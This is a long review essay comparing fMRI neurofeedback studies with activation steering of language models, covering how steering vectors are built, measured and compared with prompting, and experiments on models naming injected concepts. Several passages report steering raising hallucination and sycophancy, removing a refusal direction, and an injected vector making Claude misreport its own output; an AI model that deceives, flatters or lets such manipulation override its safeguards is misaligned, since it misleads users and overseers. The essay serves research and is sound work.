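Breathing is another possible explanation, particularly for changes in the brain signal. It alters the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes blood flow in the brain and therefore the fMRI signal. People may learn to breathe in a way that improves their score, and researchers may mistake this for control over neural activity. Heunis, Lamerichs and colleagues (2020), in *Quality and denoising in real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, note that 62 of the 99 experiments in Thibault's review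 did not report taking breathing into account.

More recent studies have not solved this problem. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, reviewed 227 studies. Of these, 31% reported some measure against the effects of breathing or heartbeat during training, but in some cases researchers only told people to breathe steadily. Only six studies used recordings of breathing or heartbeat to correct the feedback.

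Zhang and colleagues also compared how well people controlled overall brain activity with and without such measures. The advantage over sham feedback was d = 0.73 with them and 0.68 without. If breathing explained most of the apparent control, correcting for it should have reduced the effect. But Zhang and colleagues warn that people may learn to control their breathing when the feedback rewards it, and their neural activity when it does not, with similar success. In one of their earlier studies, a significant difference between groups in the connectivity of two brain regions disappeared after they corrected for breathing and heartbeat. The comparison is therefore some evidence that people can succeed with corrected feedback, but little evidence of what they learned in the uncorrected studies.

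### How well hidden targets and double-blind tests answer it

In their 2019 review, Shibata and colleagues accept that placebo effects and breathing may explain some results of conventional neurofeedback, but argue that they cannot explain those of decoded neurofeedback, because people who do not know the target cannot expect the specific effect the researchers are looking for. In the double-blind experiment on fear of animals, the experimenters did not know the target either, so they could not hint at it.

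This is a good argument against a general placebo effect. Optimism about the training might make people less afraid of animals, but it would not explain why their response fell more for one feared animal, chosen at random, than for another. The face experiment is even harder to explain this way, because its two groups were trained in opposite directions. Few researchers outside decoded neurofeedback use such designs. *Meditation and neurofeedback* (2026), a review of 30 studies, describes their absence from its field as a concern.

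Even when the target is hidden, people still see their score and know when they are doing well. This matters most for the confidence experiment, since success at one task might make people more confident in general. A specific effect of 0.25 points in each direction, plus a general boost of 0.12 from earning money and feeling successful, would produce the rise of 0.37 after upward training and the fall of 0.13 after downward training. The weak result for downward training could also be due to chance, but hiding the target does not rule out a general boost.

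Shibata and colleagues reply that breathing changes the fMRI signal across the whole brain, whereas a decoder responds to a fine pattern within one region. This is only partly convincing, because such changes are not uniform. Heartbeat, for example, has a stronger effect near large blood vessels. Breathing could therefore account for part of a rising decoder score. Shibata and colleagues argue more convincingly that a change in breathing would not make people better at seeing lines at one randomly chosen angle.

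The reply's main weakness is that it has little evidence behind it. Only one of the experiments that Shibata and colleagues cite was double-blind, and it had 17 participants. They describe it as a replication of the experiment on striped patterns and electric shocks, but it used a different brain region and fears that people already had. It supports the idea that rewarding a pattern of brain activity can reduce a fear response, but it does not directly confirm the earlier result. The later phobia trial was also double-blind, but most of the improvement appeared for the control animal too.

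A sample of 17 is also too small to establish that people were unaware of the target. The 95% confidence interval for the 47% who picked the right animal runs from about 23% to 72%, so many participants could have had some idea of the target.

Double-blind testing prevents bias from expectations, but it does not make estimates from a small sample more precise. An experiment that compares each person's change for the target with their change for a control would detect a true effect of d = 0.37 about 18% of the time with 10 people and 35% of the time with 20.

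The reply is therefore most convincing where the design is strong and the effect is large, as in the face experiment. For fear, researchers have a way to rule out a placebo effect, but the evidence that they have done so comes largely from 17 people. Detecting a true d of 0.37 four times out of five would take about 60 participants, the number UCLA plans to enrol in its phobia trial.

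## How steering vectors work, and how much they change a language model's traits

Experiments on language models avoid the small samples that limit neurofeedback studies. Researchers can ask the same model hundreds of questions with and without a steering vector and measure how much its behaviour changes. Steering often has a large effect on broad traits, but a written instruction usually has about the same effect and damages the model's answers less.

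### From contrasting answers to a vector

Braun describes a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. One of the traits is a preference for small immediate rewards, and a typical question offers $10 now or $100 after a week's wait. Braun gave such questions to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from Meta with 32 layers, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. Each time, Braun recorded the 4,096 activations at layer 13 for that letter. After 250 questions, the steering vector v is the average for the impatient answers minus the average for the patient ones:

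v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations with the trait and h⁻ for activations without it. To steer the model, the operator replaces the activations h at the same layer with

h′ = h + αv

at every step as the model writes its answer. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Suppose a layer had only three activations and researchers wanted a vector for rudeness. Two rude responses give (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average (4, 1, 1). Two polite responses give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1), which average (1, 3, 1). The vector is then

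v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 3, 1) = (3, −2, 0)

The third activation has the same average in both groups, so steering does not change it. Suppose the model is writing a new reply and its activations are (2, 2, 3). The table shows how steering changes them. The last column is a simple probe score, h·v, which weights each activation by the corresponding number in v.

| Strength α | Activations after steering | Score h·v |
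|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, 3) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1, 3) | 8.5 |
| 1 | (5, 0, 3) | 15 |
| 2 | (8, −2, 3) | 28 |

The two rude responses score 7 and 13. A strength of 0.5 therefore puts the new reply among the rude ones, and a strength of 1 moves it past both, where the researchers have no examples.

Persona vectors follow the same formula but use whole responses instead of answer letters. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to play an evil character or a harmless one and gave it 20 situations, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. They used five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 responses per trait. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded responses that failed on either. They averaged the activations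 over all the words in each remaining response before taking the difference. They then tested the vector on new questions, without the instruction.

Researchers could build working vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's initial training, and vectors from early in training also steered the finished chat model. Steering therefore seems to draw on representations the model acquired long before it was trained to act as an assistant.

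A strength of 1 can be a large change in one experiment and a small one in another, because vectors and activations vary in length. In the worked example, v is 3.6 units long and the model's activations are 4.1 units long, so a strength of 1 adds a vector 87% as long as the activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations.

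Early researchers reported strong effects from steering vectors, but their tests were limited. In 2023, researchers introduced the term "representation engineering" for reading and changing traits such as honesty through a model's activations. The first version of activation addition, published the same year, used the difference between two prompts, such as "love" and "hate". According to *CBMAS* (2026), its inventors reported state-of-the-art control over sentiment and toxicity with no loss of general ability, and the developers of contrastive activation addition reported strong effects in Llama 2 in 2024. Both groups tested only single layers and a narrow range of strengths. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) write in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that most early researchers also reported only averages, on questions similar to those used to build the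 vectors.

### Measuring the effect

Before a language model picks its next word fragment, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Tan and colleagues subtract the logit of the answer without the trait from the logit of the answer with it. They average this difference over many questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line to the averages, and use its slope to measure steerability.

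Steering can produce a clear slope without changing which answer the model favours. Suppose the difference for a question is −3 at a strength of −1, −2 without steering and −1 at a strength of 1. The slope is 1, and steering at a strength of 1 raises the probability of the impatient answer from 12% to 27%, but the patient answer remains more likely at all three strengths.

The slope can also hide opposite effects on different questions. Tan and colleagues found that, for several traits, steering moved the answers to almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. Although the researchers had balanced the answer letters, some vectors still worked better when the answer showing the trait had a particular letter, so part of the slope may have nothing to do with the trait.

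For free text, researchers usually have a judge model score how strongly each response expresses the trait, from 0 to 100, and report the rise over the unsteered average. This is closer to what people mean by a trait, but the judge can miss small changes. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), steering shifted a model's internal readout of mathematical concepts, but the judge found no difference in at least 95% of comparisons. A sarcasm score also doesn't measure whether the response answers the question, so researchers need a separate score for coherence. Because the scale stops at 100, a trait that already scores 95 can rise by at most 5 points.

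With either measure, testing a vector at only one strength can't show whether it needs to be applied more strongly or can never have much effect. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models both in ordinary chat and as agents, which work through a task in several steps with tools. One vector made Llama 3.1 8B refuse requests. At one strength, its effect on the agent was 7% of its effect in chat, and at another it was 111%. The maximum effect was almost the same in both settings, but the agent needed a strength of 5.9 to reach half of it, compared with 4.8 in chat.

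### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng, Emami and Choi measured how far steering could raise 53 traits in two models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026). The traits cover how a therapist talks to clients, general style and personality, how a teacher treats young children, and how an AI agent goes about its work. They built a persona vector for each trait and added it at several layers, at strengths from 0 to 2.5. gpt-oss also judged the models' responses.

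They classified each trait by its baseline, which is its average score without steering, and its gain, which is the rise in score at a strength of 2.5, averaged over the layers:

- A trait is "natural" if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
- It is "steerable" if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- It is "intractable" if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the method cannot produce a usable vector.

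| Domain | Traits | Qwen3: steerable / natural / intractable | Qwen3: mean gain | gpt-oss: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss: mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The general row for gpt-oss covers only 18 traits because the researchers could not build a vector for "evil" in that model. The average gain across all traits was about 15 points in Qwen3 and 9 in gpt-oss.

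The averages combine very different results for individual traits. Steering raised hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen3 and 46 in gpt-oss. It also raised impoliteness by 41 points and hallucination (making up facts) by 39 in Qwen3, and playfulness by 40 and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss. At the other extreme, adding the humour vector to gpt-oss made its responses 27 points less humorous.

For the 22 traits with full records in Qwen3, the scores of individual responses had a standard deviation of about 15 points at a given layer and strength. The average gain in Qwen3 is therefore about one standard deviation, and the gain for hyperbole is nearly three. Comparing these numbers with the similar values of d in the neurofeedback experiments would be misleading, because the spread here is among one model's answers rather than among people.

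Agent traits such as resourcefulness and collaboration gain little, mostly because both models already score highly on them. Any trait with a baseline above 90 counts as natural under these cut-offs, however powerful its vector is. Subtracting the vector and measuring how far the trait falls would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also report that the baseline alone predicted whether a trait was natural, steerable or intractable for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3 and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Some of this accuracy is expected, because the baseline is part of the definition of each category.

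The map does show well which traits developers have already trained into a model. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 therapist traits as desirable. All six traits that were natural in both models, such as empathy and trustworthiness, were among those seven, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural. The large gains are therefore mostly for behaviour that developers train models to avoid. The pattern is clear, although it rests on only one psychologist's judgement.

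The individual gains are less precise than the table suggests:

- Averaging over layers understates what an operator could achieve at the best layer, which was most often layer 20 in Qwen3 and layer 15 in gpt-oss.
- The researchers multiplied each vector by 2.5 whatever its length, so traits with longer vectors received a larger dose.
- Moving the cut-off for the gain from 10 to 5 or 15 changed the category of up to ten traits per model.
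- The gains measure only the trait, so some of them may have come with less coherent text.

Zeng and colleagues also did not use random vectors to check for the effects of general disturbance. Raj (2026) ran this kind of control in *How Far Can You Steer?*, testing seven behaviours in four other models. Vectors built from contrasting answers had much larger effects than random vectors of the same length or vectors built from examples with shuffled labels. General disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the large gains, although the two experiments share few traits and no models.

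### Steering two traits at once

Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3 by adding both vectors at layer 20, each at a strength of 2.5. They compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone. In 64 pairs, both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points.

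| Type of pair | Pairs | Both traits survive | One dominates | Both collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. In other words, the model expresses a natural trait even without its vector, so the trait does not depend on the vector having its full effect.

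The collapses could be due to conflict between the traits or to steering the model too strongly. The collapsing pairs included anger with evil and evil with sycophancy, which do not look like opposites. The vectors in collapsing pairs were also more alike than those in other pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Two equally long vectors with that similarity add up to one about 1.6 times as long as either, so the model was steered considerably more strongly than in the single-trait tests. The researchers tested pairs only at full strength. Repeating the test with both vectors at a lower strength would show whether the traits are incompatible.

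### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting is the obvious standard for judging steering, because anyone who wants a more sarcastic model can ask for sarcasm. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 500 targets in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The models received everyday instructions, and a judge gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the target, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so a response that scored 0 on any one got 0 overall. They also tested how well each vector detected its target in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

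| Method | Detecting the target | Producing the target (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.89 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The researchers tried full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and on 20 targets. Prompting scored about 0.71 on that model, close to full fine-tuning's score.

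The vectors in the last three rows detected their targets equally well, but one was more than five times as good as another at inducing them. A vector that detects a concept accurately can therefore be a poor way to induce it.

However, AxBench provides little evidence about traits, because most of its targets are topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or details of wording. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language style at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest target might be autonomy, the next might be autonomy through self-directed choices, and the most specific might be the exact word "self-authored". The table gives the combined scores for personality, from 0 to 4, averaged over the three models.

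| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Instruction | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Difference of means | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Trained vector | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

For broad traits, steering with the difference of means did as well as a plain instruction. It failed completely at producing exact wording, which fits the idea that it induces a general disposition rather than a particular sentence. Steering therefore did poorly on AxBench partly because of the targets chosen, although an instruction with a few examples still did best at every level.

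*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits, but steered responses were much less coherent and relevant. Across all trials, including those on other kinds of behaviour, they averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted responses, and 44 for relevance, compared with about 80. Xu and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best overall score on separate questions, which probably explains much of the difference.

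Newer steering methods have narrowed or closed the gap with prompting for some targets. A method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat prompting on the "Big Five" personality traits, emotion and truthfulness in all three models tested, but prompting remained best on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes interventions trained at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. The best version beat prompting in all three models in one test and in three of four models in another.

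*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found less favourable results. No steering method produced the target more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects, such as worse reasoning or less fluent text. The comparison included the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, which was very effective but had larger side effects. The two results are compatible, since a method can produce the target more strongly than prompting and still be worse overall once side effects are counted.

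Success with a trained vector is also weaker evidence about the model's representations than success with a difference of means. A difference of means is computed from activity that already accompanies the trait. Training instead finds any vector that produces the desired text, and the model may never use that vector's direction for the trait on its own.

Fewer studies compare steering with fine-tuning on the same target. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does so for the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. On an English test that penalises this bias, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 95.0 with steering, 98.6 with fine-tuning and 81.7 when told to reason step by step. Steering came close to fine-tuning, but the result may not carry over to character traits because this is a narrow reasoning bias.

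### What higher strengths cost

Increasing the steering strength usually strengthens the trait at first but lowers the quality of the answers. In AxBench, every increase in strength made responses less relevant to the instruction for all the steering methods. Xu and colleagues found that the combined score peaked at moderate strengths, beyond which the loss of relevance and fluency outweighed any further gain in the trait.

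*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation that matches the worked example. During training, a model's later layers learn to process only the kinds of activations that normally occur. A small push keeps the activations within this normal region, but a large one moves them outside it, where the later layers process them poorly. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers assumed its central premise in their model. The curves are also more regular for some traits than for others. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), results for a simple concept such as joy fitted the theoretical predictions better than those for a harder one such as lying.

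How much general ability a model loses depends heavily on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One method stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered model at every strength tested. Another lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 16 points. It was meant to push only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary, but ordinary text also fell on that side, so the method steered harmless questions too.

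To limit this trade-off, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect for each behaviour and direction without lowering scores on three general tests, including MMLU, by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then checked the chosen settings on new questions. The effects on behaviour carried over, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new questions. But only 37.5% of settings both changed behaviour and stayed within the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit and 76.8% for the 5-point limit.

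The figure for the 1-point limit is low partly because Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to stay within the limit. If steering made 2.5% of 1,500 answers wrong and corrected just as many, there would be no net loss of accuracy, but the margin of error alone would be about one point. The failures at 3 and 5 points are harder to attribute to the margin of error.

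Settings that passed the three tests could still damage other abilities, and their effects on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free text. Yang and colleagues gave steered models prompts unlike those used to build the vectors. The target trait often remained just as strong, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant, so an operator who checked only for the trait would not notice the damage.

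## Why steering fails for some traits, prompts and tests

A steering vector that works on average can still leave some answers unchanged and push others in the wrong direction. Researchers can partly predict which traits will have this problem by examining the activations used to build the vector. It is harder to tell whether a successful vector has changed more than the model's questionnaire answers.

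### Failures behind a good average

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering often backfires on individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets, each with questions about one trait or attitude. Steering made the answer that showed the trait less likely for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A vector unrelated to the trait would move roughly half the questions each way, so 50% is no better than chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's choice.

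Braun's thesis gives more detail on the same experiments. In the six datasets where steering worked best, it raised the logit difference by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the prompts used to build the vector. A rise of that size multiplies the odds of the trait answer by between 8 and 23. Yet steering lowered the logit difference on 10% to 23% of the questions in these datasets. In the six worst datasets, it did so on about half the questions, and some of the vectors lowered the difference on average.

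The pattern of failures differs between traits. Tan and colleagues found that the effects of steering on individual questions varied widely around a single peak for willingness to be corrected, but formed two separate clusters for the preference for immediate rewards. The average effect describes a trait with two clusters poorly, because few questions show an effect close to it.

Some of this variation comes from the bias towards particular answer letters described in the previous section. The model was easier to steer towards answer B in the test of willingness to be corrected, but towards answer A in a test of its awareness of being a language model. In some datasets, much of the variation between questions was explained by whether the trait answer was A or B and whether it was "yes" or "no".

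Tan and colleagues also found that traits that were easier to steer in Llama 2 7B tended to be easier to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

For other kinds of steering, success depends heavily on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of its three methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, into a vector. If the vector works, adding it to the model should make the examples unnecessary. Function vectors recovered at least 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching for better settings raised this to 52%, but that figure is generous because the researchers counted the best result from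 each search. Task vectors reached the same standard in 35% of combinations.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of different layers. Its inventors had tested it only on first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that it helped those models, but it brought no significant improvement on most measures in eight of the ten models they tested. None of the three methods targets a character trait, so these results don't contradict Tan and colleagues, but they show that testing a method on only one or two models can be misleading.

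### Predicting which traits will respond

Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits and found that steering can appear to fail when the model already expresses the trait strongly. Braun studied another reason, that the examples of a trait may not share a direction in the model's activations.

Write Δᵢ for the difference in activations between the responses with and without the trait in pair i, and n for the number of pairs. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine similarity to it:

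agreement = (1/n) × Σ (Δᵢ·v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is close to 1 if every pair differs in the same direction, and close to 0 if the differences are scattered.

Separability is about how much the two groups of responses overlap. Braun measured it with the discriminability index, d′. Each response first gets a score for how far its activations lie along v. The index is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a group:

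d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

The m's are the two average scores and the s's are the standard deviations. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio instead, which counts the spread in every direction and not only along v:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

V⁺ is the sum of the variances of all the activations across the responses with the trait, and V⁻ is the same sum for the responses without it.

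The rudeness example from the previous section gives high values on all three measures. Pairing the responses in the order listed there gives the differences (2, −1, 1) and (4, −3, −1), which point in similar directions. Now suppose the model represents flattery differently by topic. On the first topic, a flattering response has activations (7, 1, 2) and a plain one has (1, 1, 2). On the second, the flattering response has (1, 4, 2) and the plain one has (3, 2, 2).

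| | Rudeness | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the first pair | (2, −1, 1) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Difference in the second pair | (4, −3, −1) | (−2, 2, 0) |
| Steering vector | (3, −2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Directional agreement | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Discriminability index | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.3 | 0.4 |

The flattery vector raises the first activation, but flattery on the second topic lowers it. The cosine similarity between the vector and the activation difference for that topic's pair is −0.32, so steering may well make the model less flattering on that topic. If the model represents a trait as several different behaviours, steering could fail in this way no matter how many examples the researchers collected.

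Across the 36 datasets, Braun found that higher directional agreement and higher separability were each associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Researchers can compute either measure before steering, much as they can check decoder accuracy before neurofeedback.

Braun also trained probes to find the directions that best separated the two groups of responses. The probes separated the groups completely, even for traits that were hard to steer. This does not establish that the model represents those traits clearly in a direction the steering vector misses, because Braun fitted and tested the probes on the same 1,000 sets of activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than data points, a probe can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

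### How well the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this work to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their 38 datasets covered 26 personality traits and attitudes, five kinds of truthfulness and seven areas of safety. They built a vector at each layer from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models, and from 0.58 to 0.81 for the personality datasets alone.

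Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so the correlation could have arisen because some layers are better for steering than others. It was still 0.74 after the researchers adjusted for layer. The correlation for directional agreement was almost as strong (0.68 after the same adjustment). However, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the data points provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

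They then used artificial data to investigate why the ratio works. They created spaces with a known true direction for a trait and many other directions for unrelated features. Each example combined some amount of the trait with 20 to 120 of the other features, and the examples representing the trait had slightly more of it on average. They computed a steering vector from 400 pairs of examples in the usual way and measured its cosine similarity to the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but a much weaker correlation (−0.33) with the number of other active features.

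A low ratio may therefore indicate that the vector consists largely of accidental differences between the examples. But the design of the artificial test almost guaranteed this result. The researchers varied how much more of the trait the positive examples contained than the negative ones, and a larger gap raises both the ratio and the accuracy of the vector. They also gave every artificial trait a single true direction. A trait in a real model may have no single true direction, as in the flattery example, and the test cannot show how often steering fails for that reason.

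Vector length is another possible explanation for part of the correlation. At the same steering strength, a longer vector changes the model's activations more, and the square of its length is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Directional agreement is also linked to length, because differences that point the same way have a longer average than differences that partly cancel. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets. The full ratio was the better predictor in five of the six models, so length is not the whole explanation, but it could be a large part. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would show how much. Length is a less plausible explanation for Braun's finding on questions that moved the wrong way, because shortening a vector does not change its direction.

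Both studies are correlational, and one of Braun's results suggests that raising directional agreement does not by itself improve steering. Braun built some vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show the trait or to avoid it. These prompts gave much higher agreement, and for most traits ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500. Yet the vectors steered the model no better on average, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences within pairs aligned partly because of the instructions and not only because of the trait. The measure is useful for comparing traits when researchers build all the vectors in the same way, but a high value does not guarantee that steering will work.

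All of these results also come from multiple-choice questions and from vectors calculated as a difference of averages. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure fluency, and they warn that a well-separated trait might be easy to steer while the text still becomes less fluent.

### When the prompt or the task changes

Operators will usually apply a vector to prompts unlike those used to build it. Tan and colleagues tested vectors on such prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They put some of these instructions in the user's message and others in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. In some tests, the system prompt encouraged a trait while the user's message discouraged it.

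Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally remained easy with the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. Rank correlation measures only how similar the order of the traits stayed. The effects were smaller on average with the new prompts, and a few traits lost much more of their effect than others.

Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The relationship was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it is a problem for using steering as a safeguard. The vector may be less effective when a user has persuaded the model to behave unusually, which is when the operator needs it.

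Braun and colleagues changed the prompts used to build the vector and kept the test the same. They compared seven types, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. But vectors for the same trait often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. For many pairs of prompt types, the effects of steering had a correlation above 0.8 across the 36 datasets. The correlations were much lower across individual questions, and some were negative.

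This makes it hard to treat any one of these vectors as the model's representation of the trait. Kelkar and colleagues also found, with their vectors for sceptics and judges, that nearly unrelated directions can shift the same average. These directions may work through different mechanisms, which would explain why they succeed and fail on different questions.

Steering has had mixed results across larger changes of task. Pinto's agent needed a higher steering strength than the same model in chat, and the effects that Raj measured on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free text. An operator therefore has to test a vector on the task where it will be used. Good results on a different task are encouraging, but the operator can't use them to determine the right strength or predict which cases will go wrong.

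### What a model says about itself and what it does

Many of the datasets Braun and Tan used are questionnaires. One item in the test of willingness to manipulate people asks whether the model would say, "I will clearly communicate my true motives and intentions", even at a cost to its goals. The answer "no" counts as evidence of the trait. Steering that makes this answer more likely changes how the model describes itself, but the test doesn't show whether the model manipulates anyone.

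Such answers can be informative. According to Bhattarai and Alhanai, earlier researchers found that steering effects on multiple-choice answers generally correlate with how strongly the trait appears in free text. But free text can also be a kind of self-description. In the sycophancy experiment, for example, the steered Gemma voiced disagreement without changing its answer.

Experiments show that fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour accurately. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions, and the models could describe these tendencies when asked (cited in Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses a similar experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features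 when making a decision. The models then reported the weights accurately, but Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models might be recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their own processing.

Fine-tuning could teach a model a fact about itself along with the new behaviour. A steered model has no chance to learn such a fact, so its self-description might match its behaviour less closely. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards risk-taking, asking it in a questionnaire how much risk it likes to take, and then having it choose between real gambles in a game. If its answers changed at a lower steering strength than its choices, researchers who used only the questionnaire would overestimate how far the trait had spread.

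An injected pattern can also change a model's account of what it has just done. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's account depended on its activations. One would want a genuine report to depend on them, but this dependence also allowed Lindsey to make the account false.

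### Naming an injected concept

Lindsey also tested directly whether models can tell what researchers have added to their activations. Lindsey computed each of 50 vectors by taking the activations for a request to talk about one word and subtracting the average for other words. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say that it detected something before mentioning the word, and name the concept correctly.

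Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best at detecting injections among the nine public Claude models tested. They succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, so the figure somewhat overstates how well they usually do. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine claimed to detect one. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

An injected vector can change what a model writes without changing what it reports about itself. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At higher strengths, the model often lost track of the question and wrote about the injected concept instead.

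Other researchers have since repeated the experiment in models with downloadable weights. Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests of 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The table shows results at the best layer for Qwen and Llama, and at a fairly low steering strength for Gemma.

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | False alarms |
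|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

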